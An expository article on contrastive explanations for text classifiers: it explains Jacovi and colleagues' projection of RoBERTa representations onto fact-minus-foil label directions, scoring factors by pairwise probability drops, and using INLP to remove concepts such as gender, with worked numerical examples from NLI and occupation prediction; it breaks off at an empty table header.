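# Contrastive explanations by projecting representations onto label-contrast directions

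## Why one label rather than another: the question and the classifiers

A contrastive explanation gives the reasons a text classifier assigned an input one label rather than a specific other label. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), Alon Jacovi, Swabha Swayamdipta, Shauli Ravfogel, Yanai Elazar, Yejin Choi and Yoav Goldberg proposed a way to compute such explanations from the classifier's internal numbers. They posted the paper in March 2021, presented it that November at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing, and released their code.

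Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a biography that a classifier labels "dentist". If the alternative is "accountant", almost any medical content in the text counts as evidence for "dentist". If the alternative is "surgeon", most of that content is not useful, because surgeons' biographies also mention patients and clinics, and details about teeth would be more useful. A single list of important words for "dentist" does not distinguish these two cases. Their method fixes the alternative label first. It keeps only the part of the classifier's internal representation that separates the two labels, removes a candidate cause from the input, and measures how much the choice between the two labels shifts.

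### Fact and foil

The idea comes from philosophy. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Peter Lipton held that to explain a phenomenon is to give its cause. But events have many causes, and people cite very few of them. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton traced part of this selectiveness to the question being asked. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has a famine rather than another country that had the same drought. To explain that, one might cite the government's failure to store food. Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative that did not happen the foil. In a classifier, the fact is the label the model chose, written $y^*$, and the foil is the alternative label someone asks about, written $y'$.

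Psychologists reached a similar view. Hilton (1991) argues in *A conversational model of causal explanation* that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". The explainer compares what happened with a contrast case and treats whatever the two share as background. One of Hilton's examples is the American decision to drop the atomic bomb on Japan. The war was a necessary condition, but the two countries would also have been at war if the United States had kept fighting with conventional weapons, so the war cannot explain why it used the bomb instead. If the contrast case changes, and the question is why the United States bombed Japan in 1945 rather than North Korea in 1951, the answer becomes the absence of any fear of nuclear retaliation.

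Hiring decisions work the same way. Suppose a firm hires an applicant with an engineering degree and ten years' experience. Her degree may explain why the firm chose her over someone without one, but not why it chose her over an applicant with the same degree and two years' experience, even though the job may well have required the degree.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this literature to computer scientists in a survey that drew on more than 250 publications. Miller argued, among other things, that contrastive explanations take less work to give. Explaining why an image shows a beetle requires listing everything that makes an arthropod a beetle, but to explain why it shows a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to say that it has six legs. Reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?" doesn't reduce the work, since Lipton had shown that answering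 this amounts to giving all the causes of P. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, then made the case for contrastive explanation in language classifiers. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he chose it over tea. Likewise, they argued, an explanation of why a model predicted a class is hard to understand unless it contrasts that class with another.

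Not everyone accepts that all explanations are contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some why-questions have no foil, since a person may simply be curious how a fact came about and want the uninterrupted causal chain. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* recounts a similar dispute in philosophy of science, where some hold that every scientific explanation is contrastive, some that none genuinely is, and others that the disagreement is merely linguistic. The classifier method does not depend on resolving this dispute, because it requires only that people sometimes want to know why a classifier chose one label rather than another, and they plainly do.

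Lipton left open a more awkward problem for the method. On Lipton's account, a contrastive explanation cites a cause that made the difference, meaning a cause of the fact with no counterpart on the side of the foil. This works well for comparing two actual cases. Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, because Smith had syphilis and Jones did not. It works less well for a single case with two incompatible outcomes, such as mercury that rose in a thermometer rather than falling. A classifier's decision is like the thermometer case, with one text and two labels, only one of which can be chosen. Lipton also noted that there is seldom only one causal difference, and that several may work against each other. So anyone who wants to explain a classifier contrastively has to say what "making the difference" means for a single input, and needs some way to tell how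 much difference each cause makes.

### Guessing the foil

People rarely state their foils. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, the famous answer was "because that's where the money is". This explains why Sutton robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wondered why he robbed anything.

*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) tested how listeners work out the intended contrast. The study used five scenarios in three versions each and split 200 participants into four groups. One group read, for example, that Sally opened a window, saw the question "Why did Sally open the window?", and picked whether the questioner meant why Sally opened it instead of Frank, why she opened it instead of leaving it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. The other three groups chose from the same alternatives but never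 saw the question. One group picked what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another picked the alternative closest to what happened, and the last picked what could have happened instead.

The last of these, which Besch and Gerstenberg call hindsight expectation, best predicted the choice of foil. Its correlation with the foil choices was .82, against .62 for closeness and .58 for prior expectation. The three measures overlap heavily, so the ranking is less clear-cut than these correlations make it look. But a second analysis, of participants' individual choices, also put hindsight expectation first, and in that analysis prior expectation did worse than assuming that all three foils were equally likely. Listeners seem to revise their idea of what the questioner had expected in light of the outcome. However, participants chose in writing from three ready-made foils for a small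 set of everyday scenes, and people who must come up with a foil themselves may behave differently.

Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models. The models' most frequent choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 vignettes for Llama-3.1-70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, and 6 and 5 for two much smaller models. Stronger models have appeared since. Besch and Gerstenberg advised that a person who asks a chatbot a why-question may have to state the foil. Jacovi and colleagues don't have to guess the foil, because their method takes it as an input. The user names it, or the program runs through every other label in turn. When the classifier has made a mistake, they use the correct label, which is the natural foil.

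### Causes as things one can change

The other half of the method is the interventionist account of causation, on which C is a cause of E if changing C in the right way would change E. The best-known philosophical version is James Woodward's, from 2003. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the idea with a barometer. Its reading correlates with storms because atmospheric pressure drives both. Setting the dial by hand, without regard to the pressure, does not change the weather, so the reading does not cause the storm.

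"In the right way" means that the change must be surgical, so that it can affect E only through C. If a doctor gives patients a drug and they recover because being treated cheered them up, the doctor's action changed the outcome but the drug did not.

Both examples have counterparts in text classification. Suppose a classifier often labels biographies containing "she" as "nurse". As with the barometer, this is only a correlation, since the classifier may be relying on the pronoun or on other words that tend to accompany it. To find out, we can remove the pronoun and run the classifier again. This raises the placebo problem, because removing a word leaves an odd sentence, and the oddness itself may change the output.

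Still, a classifier is far easier to experiment on than the weather. Lipton remarked that the ideal experiment would compare an instance in the actual world with the same instance in a nearby possible world, but that since nobody can do this, we look for a similar case instead. With a classifier we can come close to the ideal by putting the same text in twice, with one thing altered, while the classifier itself stays fixed. Jacovi and colleagues call the altered thing a factor. It can be a word or short span of the text, which they call a highlight, or an abstract property such as the gender of the person described, which they call a concept.

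This combines two kinds of "what if" in a single explanation, and Miller warns against confusing them. One concerns a hypothetical cause, namely what the classifier would have done without some factor, and the other concerns a hypothetical outcome, the foil. The method removes the factor and measures how the balance between the actual outcome and the foil changes.

### The two tasks

Jacovi and colleagues tried the method on two standard problems. In one, natural language inference (NLI), the input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise contradicts it, and neutral if neither holds. In one pair, the premise describes a football coach telling a player what to do, and the hypothesis is that the coach knows how to play football. The dataset's label is neutral. A reader puzzled by this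 label would almost always ask why it isn't entailment rather than why it isn't contradiction.

The examples come from SNLI, which has about 570,000 sentence pairs, and MultiNLI, which is more varied and includes transcribed conversation. Both contain accidental patterns that let a model get many answers right without properly comparing the sentences, so they are a good place to look for suspicious causes of a model's answers.

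The other problem is occupation prediction on BIOS, a dataset of biographies that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. Each biography is labelled with an occupation and a binary gender, a simplification that Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge. They dropped "model", leaving 27 of the 28 occupations, because too many of its labels were wrong. It included people described as role models and an actor described as "a model vegetarian". The classifier never receives the gender label, but it can infer gender from names and pronouns in the text. Gender balance also varies by occupation, with men making up 9% of the nurses in the data and 47% of the physicians. A classifier could therefore use gender to distinguish nurses from physicians but rely on it little for other distinctions, and a single overall importance score for gender would hide this difference.

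An NLI prediction has two possible foils, while a BIOS prediction has 26, most of which few people would think to ask about.

### From text to probabilities

The classifier for both tasks is RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model trained to fill in blanked-out words in large amounts of text. Jacovi and colleagues fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on labelled examples of each task. It reached 90.1% accuracy on the sentence pairs in MultiNLI and 87.52% on the biographies in BIOS.

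The classifier has two parts. The encoder, by far the larger part, is a deep neural network that turns the input text into a list of 1,024 numbers. This list is the representation, $\mathbf{h}$, and one can think of it as a point in 1,024-dimensional space. Everything the classifier uses to pick a label has to be in $\mathbf{h}$, though usually no single number in it has a meaning a person could name.

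After the encoder comes one linear layer, a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ with one row of 1,024 weights for each label: three rows for NLI, 27 for BIOS. To score a label $y$, the layer multiplies each number in $\mathbf{h}$ by the matching weight in that label's row $\mathbf{w}_y$ and adds up the products. The result is a raw score, or logit:

$$z_y = \mathbf{w}_y \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

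$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The model predicts the label with the highest logit, which also has the highest probability. The denominator includes every label, so changing any logit changes all the probabilities. Here is an invented NLI example in which deleting a word from the hypothesis raises the contradiction logit and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Label | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
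|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 2.0 | 0.705 | 2.0 | 0.506 |
| neutral | 1.0 | 0.259 | 1.0 | 0.186 |
| contradiction | −1.0 | 0.035 | 1.5 | 0.307 |

Deleting the word lowers the probability of entailment by about 0.2, so its ordinary importance score for entailment would be high. But the word favors entailment only over contradiction, since entailment is 2.72 times as probable as neutral both before and after the deletion. Giving this word as the answer to "why entailment rather than neutral?" would therefore answer a different question, as Sutton did.

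The ratio stays put because the denominator cancels when one probability is divided by another:

$$\frac{p(y^*)}{p(y')} = e^{\,z_{y^*} - z_{y'}}, \qquad z_{y^*} - z_{y'} = (\mathbf{w}_{y^*} - \mathbf{w}_{y'}) \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

Anything in $\mathbf{h}$ that raises both logits by the same amount doesn't affect the choice between fact and foil, much as the war with Japan didn't in Hilton's example. The choice depends on $\mathbf{h}$ only through its component along the difference between the two labels' rows of $\mathbf{W}$, which is a single direction in the 1,024-dimensional space.

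## Projecting onto the difference between two labels

The contrast direction is the fact's row of weights minus the foil's:

$$\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{w}_{y^*} - \mathbf{w}_{y'}$$

The fact's logit exceeds the foil's by $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}$, so the fact scores higher than the foil exactly when this number is positive. Many classifiers also add a constant, called a bias, to each logit. The fact then scores higher when $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_{y^*} - b_{y'}$ is positive. The biases are the same for every text, so removing a word or a concept can't change them.

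If a direction $\mathbf{v}$ is orthogonal to $\mathbf{u}$, then $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v} = 0$, which means $\mathbf{w}_{y^*} \cdot \mathbf{v} = \mathbf{w}_{y'} \cdot \mathbf{v}$. Moving the representation along $\mathbf{v}$ therefore changes both logits by the same amount and does not affect the choice between the two labels. For example, legal vocabulary might change the logits for "attorney" and "paralegal" equally.

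Jacovi and colleagues discard all of these directions at once. Their contrastive projection replaces $\mathbf{h}$ with its shadow on the line through $\mathbf{u}$:

$$\mathbf{h}_u = \frac{\mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^\top}{\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{u}}\,\mathbf{h} = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}}{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{u}}\,\mathbf{u}$$

The second form is easier to read. The dot product $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}$ is the fact's score minus the foil's. Dividing by $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{u}$ corrects for the length of $\mathbf{u}$, and multiplying by $\mathbf{u}$ turns the number back into a vector that the final layer can take as input. The projection keeps only the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along $\mathbf{u}$, which is one dimension out of 1,024.

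An invented classifier with three labels and a three-number representation makes this concrete. Suppose the numbers measure legal work, a gender-linked cue and music. (Real representations don't come with such tidy axes.) For a biography with $\mathbf{h} = (1, 0.5, 0.1)$, the classifier predicts "attorney":

| Label | Weight on legal work | Weight on gender-linked cue | Weight on music | Logit | Probability |
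|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| attorney | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.710 |
| paralegal | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.261 |
| DJ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.029 |

To explain why attorney scores higher than paralegal, we subtract paralegal's row from attorney's, which gives $\mathbf{u} = (0, 2, 0)$. The legal weights cancel, leaving only the gender-linked cue. Since $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h} = 1$ and $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{u} = 4$, the projected representation is $(0, 0.5, 0)$. The final layer gives it logits of 0.5 for attorney, −0.5 for paralegal and 0 for DJ, so attorney still leads paralegal by 1.

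With DJ as the foil, $\mathbf{u} = (3, 1, -3)$ and the projected representation is about $(0.51, 0.17, -0.51)$. The music value has gone from slightly positive to clearly negative, though the biography is the same. So the projection keeps the total lead of fact over foil and spreads it across the features in the proportions set by $\mathbf{u}$, rather than selecting the relevant features.

### Scoring a factor

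To measure how much a factor matters, Jacovi and colleagues compare fact and foil on their own. The pairwise probability is the fact's share of the probability that the two labels hold between them. Because the softmax denominator cancels, it depends on a single number:

$$\frac{p(y^*)}{p(y^*) + p(y')} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}}} = \sigma(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h})$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In the example, attorney has a pairwise probability of $\sigma(1) = 0.731$ against paralegal and $\sigma(3.2) = 0.961$ against DJ.

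Next comes the intervention, which removes a factor and produces a new representation $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$. The contrast score is the drop in pairwise probability:

$$\delta = \sigma(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}) - \sigma(\mathbf{u} \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}})$$

A positive score means that the factor favored the fact over the foil, and a negative one that it favored the foil. Setting each axis of the example to zero in turn gives these scores:

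| Factor removed | δ against paralegal | δ against DJ |
|---|---|---|
| legal work | 0 | 0.411 |
| gender-linked cue | 0.231 | 0.024 |
| music | 0 | −0.010 |

Jacovi and colleagues use the score in two ways. Comparing scores down a column of this table ranks factors for a fixed foil. The gender-linked cue ranks first for attorney over paralegal, and the legal work ranks first for attorney over DJ. Comparing scores along a row ranks foils for a fixed factor, showing, for example, which alternative the gender-linked cue helped to rule out. An ordinary importance score would rank the legal work first for either foil, since removing it lowers attorney's full probability by 0.253, against 0.226 for the gender-linked cue.

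Ranking factors for a fixed foil is safer than ranking foils. For a fixed foil, every factor starts from the same pairwise probability, so ranking by $\delta$ gives the same order as ranking by the drop in $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}$. Across foils the starting points differ, and the sigmoid is flat at its ends. A factor that cuts the fact's lead from 6 to 4 scores only 0.016, while one that cuts it from 1 to 0 scores 0.231. In the table, removing the gender-linked cue lowers attorney's lead over paralegal by 1 and its lead over DJ by 0.5, yet the scores differ almost tenfold. Close rivals therefore tend to rank high among foils partly because they are close.

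### Why the projection leaves the score alone

Jacovi and colleagues spell out only part of what follows from these definitions. The dot product of $\mathbf{u}$ with the projected representation is

$$\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}_u = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}}{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{u}}\,(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

The projection does not change the pairwise probability, which depends only on $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}$, because it leaves that dot product unchanged. The same holds for $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$, so projecting after removing a factor gives exactly the same $\delta$ as removing the factor alone. The score is contrastive because it compares two logits, both of which are available from the unmodified classifier.

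This depends on removing the factor before projecting, because the reverse order can change the score. In the example with DJ as the foil, projecting and then setting the legal axis to zero leaves attorney a lead of 1.68 rather than 0.2, and the score for legal work falls from 0.411 to 0.117. We can learn little about the biography from the smaller score, since the projection had already replaced the original legal value with one that depends on $\mathbf{u}$.

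*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) describes the projection of Jacovi and colleagues but uses the logit difference directly instead. It breaks down an image classifier's penultimate layer into ten visual concepts per class and divides the gap between the target and foil logits among those concepts. For beagle against English foxhound, a pair the classifier often confuses, several important concepts raised both logits, and subtraction alone partly cancelled their contributions, as it did with the legal weights above. For beagle against Rhodesian ridgeback, which the classifier confuses less, more of the concepts clearly favored beagle. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two concepts that the method ranked highest moved the gap further in the predicted direction than removing two random ones.

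### What the projection does change

The projection has an effect of its own only on the full distribution over labels. Jacovi and colleagues measured this effect on BIOS by applying the projection without any other intervention and comparing the classifier's probabilities before and after. Their measure was the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The ordinary KL divergence from a distribution $p$ to a distribution $q$ is the average of $\ln(p/q)$, weighted by $p$, and it usually comes out differently if $p$ and $q$ swap places. The symmetrised form, which *Fast proxy centers for Jeffreys centroids* (2024) also calls the Jeffreys divergence, adds the two directions together:

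$$J(p, q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. (Some authors average the two directions instead, which halves every figure but keeps their order.)

Jacovi and colleagues found a divergence of 2.195 with attorney as the fact and paralegal as the foil, and 0.528 with DJ as the foil. With paralegal as the fact and attorney as the foil, it was 4.680. They interpret the larger figures as a sign that attorneys and paralegals have much in common. Most of what suggests an attorney also suggests a paralegal, so the projection discards most of what the classifier used. It discards less when the foil is DJ because attorneys and DJs share little.

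The invented classifier produces the same pattern:

| Label | Original probability | After projecting against paralegal | After projecting against DJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| attorney | 0.710 | 0.506 | 0.570 |
| paralegal | 0.261 | 0.186 | 0.407 |
| DJ | 0.029 | 0.307 | 0.023 |
| Symmetrised KL from the original | | 0.75 | 0.10 |

DJ's term in the sum accounts for 0.66 of the 0.75 divergence, although DJ is neither the fact nor the foil. Removing the legal evidence, which kept DJ's probability low, raises that probability tenfold. The probabilities of attorney and paralegal fall by the same proportion, so their ratio stays at 2.72. When DJ is the foil, the divergence is much smaller, and most of it comes from paralegal, which is now the label outside the pair.

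The projection always preserves the ratio of the fact's probability to the foil's, so the divergence would be zero in a classifier with only two labels. Any divergence comes from discarding evidence that separated the pair from other labels, or those other labels from each other. The similarity between fact and foil affects the divergence only indirectly.

Replacing DJ with another label can change the divergence without changing how alike attorney and paralegal are. Suppose the third label were "judge", with weights $(3, 0, 0)$. The original logits would be 3.5 for attorney, 2.5 for paralegal and 3 for judge. Projecting onto the difference between attorney and paralegal would lower all three by 3, and softmax ignores a shift that is the same for every label, so the divergence would be zero. Few of the other occupations in BIOS are legal, so Jacovi and colleagues' reading is probably roughly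 right for this pair. It would be less reliable for a label set made up mostly of closely related labels.

The gap between 2.195 and 4.680 also counts against reading the divergence as a measure of how much two occupations have in common, which should be the same in both directions. The projection can't explain the gap, because swapping fact and foil turns $\mathbf{u}$ into $-\mathbf{u}$, which leaves $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^\top$ unchanged. Any single biography therefore has the same projection and divergence in both directions. The gap has to come from the biographies, which differ between the two figures. One covers texts that the classifier labels "attorney", and the other covers texts that it labels "paralegal".

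In the same example, a second biography with twice the legal content and the gender-linked cue reversed has $\mathbf{h} = (2, -0.5, 0.1)$. With the same weights, the classifier labels it "paralegal", and projecting against attorney gives a divergence of 1.74 instead of 0.75. So one possible explanation for the BIOS figures is that the biographies labelled "paralegal" contained more evidence that the projection discards, though the averages alone can't confirm this.

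### One number from one layer

Every projected representation for a given pair lies on the same line, so it carries one number, the fact's lead over the foil. Two biographies with the same lead end up at the same point, even if a pronoun produced it in one and a description of courtroom work in the other. Telling them apart requires removing the pronoun and running the classifier again. The projection also acts only on the last layer, so it can't show how the encoder computed $\mathbf{h}$. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) covers every layer of a language model, but despite its title, it subtracts the representations of two inputs, not the weights of two labels.

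Each contrast direction also covers just one foil. Someone who wants to know why a BIOS biography was classified as "attorney" rather than anything else needs a separate direction for every other occupation, and gets a separate answer from each. An alternative is to contrast the fact with all the other labels together. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, re-ran such a method, which Wang and Wang had proposed for image classifiers in 2022. It starts from an ordinary explanation of the chosen class and subtracts the explanations of every other class, each weighted by its share of the remaining probability. Applied to the weights of the invented classifier, this method gives paralegal a share of 0.90 and DJ 0.10, and the combined direction is about $(0.30, 1.90, -0.30)$. This is close to the direction for paralegal alone, because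 paralegal has most of the remaining probability.

Eriksson and colleagues found something similar in real networks. They nudged the pixels of test images in the direction that each kind of explanation indicated. When the explanation contrasted the correct class with its strongest rival, or with a weighted combination of all the other classes, the nudges raised the correct class's probability and the classifier's accuracy. Nudges based on no contrast, or on an unweighted one, mainly raised the correct class's logit. So a single foil may be enough when one rival dominates. The weighted contrast gave a more detailed picture when three classes were in contention, but it addresses a broader question than "why attorney rather than paralegal?"

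### Dependence on coordinates

The last limitation is that the projection depends on the units in which each axis is measured, and the classifier's behavior doesn't determine those units. Many vectors have the same dot product with $\mathbf{u}$ as $\mathbf{h}$ does, and any of them would preserve the choice between fact and foil. The orthogonal projection is the shortest of these vectors, but changing the units can change which one is shortest.

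Suppose we double the legal-work axis, so that $\mathbf{h}$ becomes $(2, 0.5, 0.1)$, and halve the matching weights, so that attorney has $(1.5, 1, 0)$ and paralegal $(1.5, -1, 0)$. DJ has no weight on that axis and stays at $(0, 0, 3)$. Every logit stays the same for every biography, so no test of the classifier's outputs could distinguish the two versions. But the contrast direction for attorney against DJ is now $(1.5, 1, -3)$, and paralegal's probability after projection is 0.363 instead of 0.407. The divergence falls by about half, from 0.097 to 0.049, because of a change of units alone.

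Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, gives the general form of this trick. Multiplying the representation by any invertible matrix $\mathbf{D}$ and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the outputs unchanged, because the two cancel, but it can change lengths and angles. When Cain did this to the penultimate layer of a small image classifier, every prediction stayed the same, but the sets of ten nearest neighbors before and after had an average overlap of 0.72, where 1 means identical sets.

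Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, proved the corresponding result for projections. They compared removing a direction from a representation with removing it in transformed coordinates and mapping the result back. For any direction in two or more dimensions, some invertible transformation preserves every linear score but makes the two edits differ. Rotations and reflections don't make them differ, because they preserve lengths and angles. The result also holds for the contrastive projection, which keeps one direction and removes everything at right angles to it.

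The effect of rescaling coordinates varies in practice. In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, a 2026 study of very small networks, rescaling each hidden unit by a factor between 0.5 and 2 changed one geometric measure of training by 2.4% on average. Jin and colleagues saw a larger effect in features from a video model. They removed ten directions that encoded whether a hand was touching an object, then trained a new classifier to detect contact from what remained. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier averaged 0.665 in the original coordinates. When they stretched the coordinates before the removal, with the largest stretch ten times the smallest, it averaged 0.776. The two versions had been equally informative before any removal. They call this part of their work exploratory, and they accept that a researcher may study the geometry of a particular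 set of coordinates if the researcher states which set it is.

In Jacovi and colleagues' work, the problem directly affects the KL figures. It does not affect the step from representations to $\delta$, which uses only logits. But it can still affect $\delta$ through the intervention, because INLP, the tool they use to remove a concept, is a series of orthogonal projections.

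## Removing a concept from the representation

Gender shows up in a biography's pronouns, names, titles and many weaker clues, and no edit to the text reliably removes them all. Jacovi and colleagues therefore remove concepts from the representation $\mathbf{h}$ instead. They use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*.

### Iterative nullspace projection

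INLP needs a set of representations with labels for the concept, such as biographies marked male or female. For a concept with two values, it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations. Its weights form a single vector. Divide that vector by its length to get a unit vector $\mathbf{r}$.
2. Subtract from every representation its component along $\mathbf{r}$, so that $\mathbf{h}$ becomes $\mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{r}$. The classifier can no longer tell any two texts apart.
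3. Train a new classifier on what remains and return to step 2. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common value.

A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors that it scores as zero, and step 2 projects the representations onto it. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, because nothing remains along those. After $n$ rounds the representation is

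$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{r}_i$$

One round is rarely enough because many directions contain partial information about the same concept. Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Before removal, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After ten rounds, its accuracy was 54.4%. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", only reduced it to 80.7%.

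INLP removes only linear information. After 35 rounds, the linear classifier was at 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover gender 85.0% of the time. This matters less here because the layer that chooses the label is also linear, so it can't use information that only a nonlinear classifier could find. Jacovi and colleagues warn, though, that if removing a concept changes nothing, this shows only that the last layer didn't use it, and an earlier layer may have.

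### Amnesic probing and its controls

Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP mainly to make classifiers fairer, and they retrained the last layer after removing gender from the representation. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) used INLP to study a trained model without changing its weights. They removed a property from the representation and checked whether the model's predictions got worse.

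A drop in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, since deleting any large part of a representation lowers accuracy. Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, which should lower accuracy less than removing the property does. The other gives the model the property's correct value as extra input and trains the final layer to use it. If accuracy recovers, the missing property was enough to explain the loss; otherwise, INLP also removed something else.

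In a test on BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, the model guessed words correctly 94.1% of the time before any directions were removed. Removing coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) took 264 directions and lowered accuracy to 61.9%, while removing as many random directions lowered it to 89.7%. Restoring the correct parts of speech raised accuracy to 97.3%. A linear classifier could detect the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, yet removing that information left BERT's accuracy at 94.2%. A representation can therefore contain a property that the last layer doesn't use.

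### Where the two projections meet

INLP and the contrastive projection are both orthogonal projections, but they do nearly opposite things. INLP deletes the concept's directions and keeps the rest of the representation. The contrastive projection keeps only the contrast direction $\mathbf{u}$ and deletes the rest. To see how they interact, take the fact's lead over the foil, $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}$, and remove one unit direction $\mathbf{r}$:

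$$\mathbf{u} \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{r})(\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{h})$$

Removing the concept lowers the lead by the product of two numbers. The first, $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{r}$, measures how closely the concept's direction matches the difference between the two labels. The second, $\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{h}$, measures how much of the concept this text contains. If either is zero, removing the concept doesn't affect the choice. When INLP removes several directions, the lead falls by the sum of the products for each direction, some of which may cancel.

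In the three-label example, the gender-linked cue is the second axis, so $\mathbf{r} = (0, 1, 0)$, and the biography has $\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{h} = 0.5$. The alignment $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{r}$ is 2 when attorney is contrasted with paralegal and 1 when it is contrasted with DJ. Removing the cue therefore cut attorney's lead over paralegal by $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, for a score of 0.231, and its lead over DJ by $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, for a score of 0.024.

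Jacovi and colleagues don't read the direction of gender's influence from the sign of $\delta$, because the formula can give the same $\delta$ for opposite influences. Suppose positive values on the second axis mean male. The example's other biography, which the classifier labels "paralegal", has the cue reversed, at −0.5. With paralegal as the fact, $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{r}$ is −2, so the product is again 1 and $\delta$ is again 0.231, although maleness favored the fact in one biography and counted against it in the other. The sign of $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{r}$ distinguishes the two cases. They report it as the sign of the cosine between $\mathbf{u}$ and a concept vector $\mathbf{r}$, where a plus means that the male side of the concept favors the fact.

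### Overlap, hypothesis-only cues and negation

For natural language inference, Jacovi and colleagues chose three concepts that earlier researchers had identified as shortcuts. Word overlap means that every content word in the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The "hypothesis" concept covers examples that a second model gets right without seeing the premise. Negation means that the hypothesis contains a word such as "no". They compared each score with how often the classifier predicts each label when the concept is present.

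| Concept | Fact | Predicted labels when present | δ by foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, MultiNLI | entailment | entailment 64.4%, contradiction 29.2%, neutral 6.3% | neutral 0.433, contradiction 0.006 |
| Hypothesis, MultiNLI | entailment | entailment 49.1%, contradiction 24.7%, neutral 26.2% | neutral −0.031, contradiction −0.005 |
| Hypothesis, SNLI | entailment | | neutral 0.463, contradiction 0.505 |
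| Negation | contradiction | contradiction 60.7%, entailment 21.6%, neutral 17.7% | entailment 0.195, neutral 0.051 |

Overlap is the clearest case. It separates entailment from neutral but does almost nothing to separate entailment from contradiction. This makes sense because a neutral hypothesis usually adds something the premise doesn't mention. A hypothesis made entirely of the premise's words seldom does that, but it can still contradict the premise by rearranging those words.

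The hypothesis concept had almost no effect on MultiNLI and a large effect on SNLI. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that SNLI's hypotheses contain more clues to the answer than MultiNLI's do. But the two SNLI scores are close, so even there the concept doesn't favor entailment much more over one foil than over the other.

Amnesic probing was inconclusive for negation, possibly because the last layer no longer represents it in a detectable form. So two authors rewrote 180 hypotheses by hand, half from entailment examples and half from neutral ones, adding a negation while trying to keep the meaning. For example, "The street is crowded" became "The street is not empty". The rewrites shifted the classifier toward contradiction, and away from entailment more than from neutral.

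Not every rewrite kept the meaning. For example, a couple "touching each other" became a couple "not far away from each other", which is weaker. Jacovi and colleagues also caption the table of scores as MultiNLI, but their appendix gives SNLI as the source of these sentences. The label shares come from MultiNLI. Even without this mismatch, they would suggest a slightly different result, because negated hypotheses are neutral even less often than they are entailed.

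### Gender in biographies

For occupation prediction, Jacovi and colleagues trained INLP on the gender labels in BIOS and calculated $\delta$ for every pair of occupations. These five facts had the highest scores, each shown with its most contrastive foil:

| Fact | Foil | Men in fact | Men in foil | Sign of cosine | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
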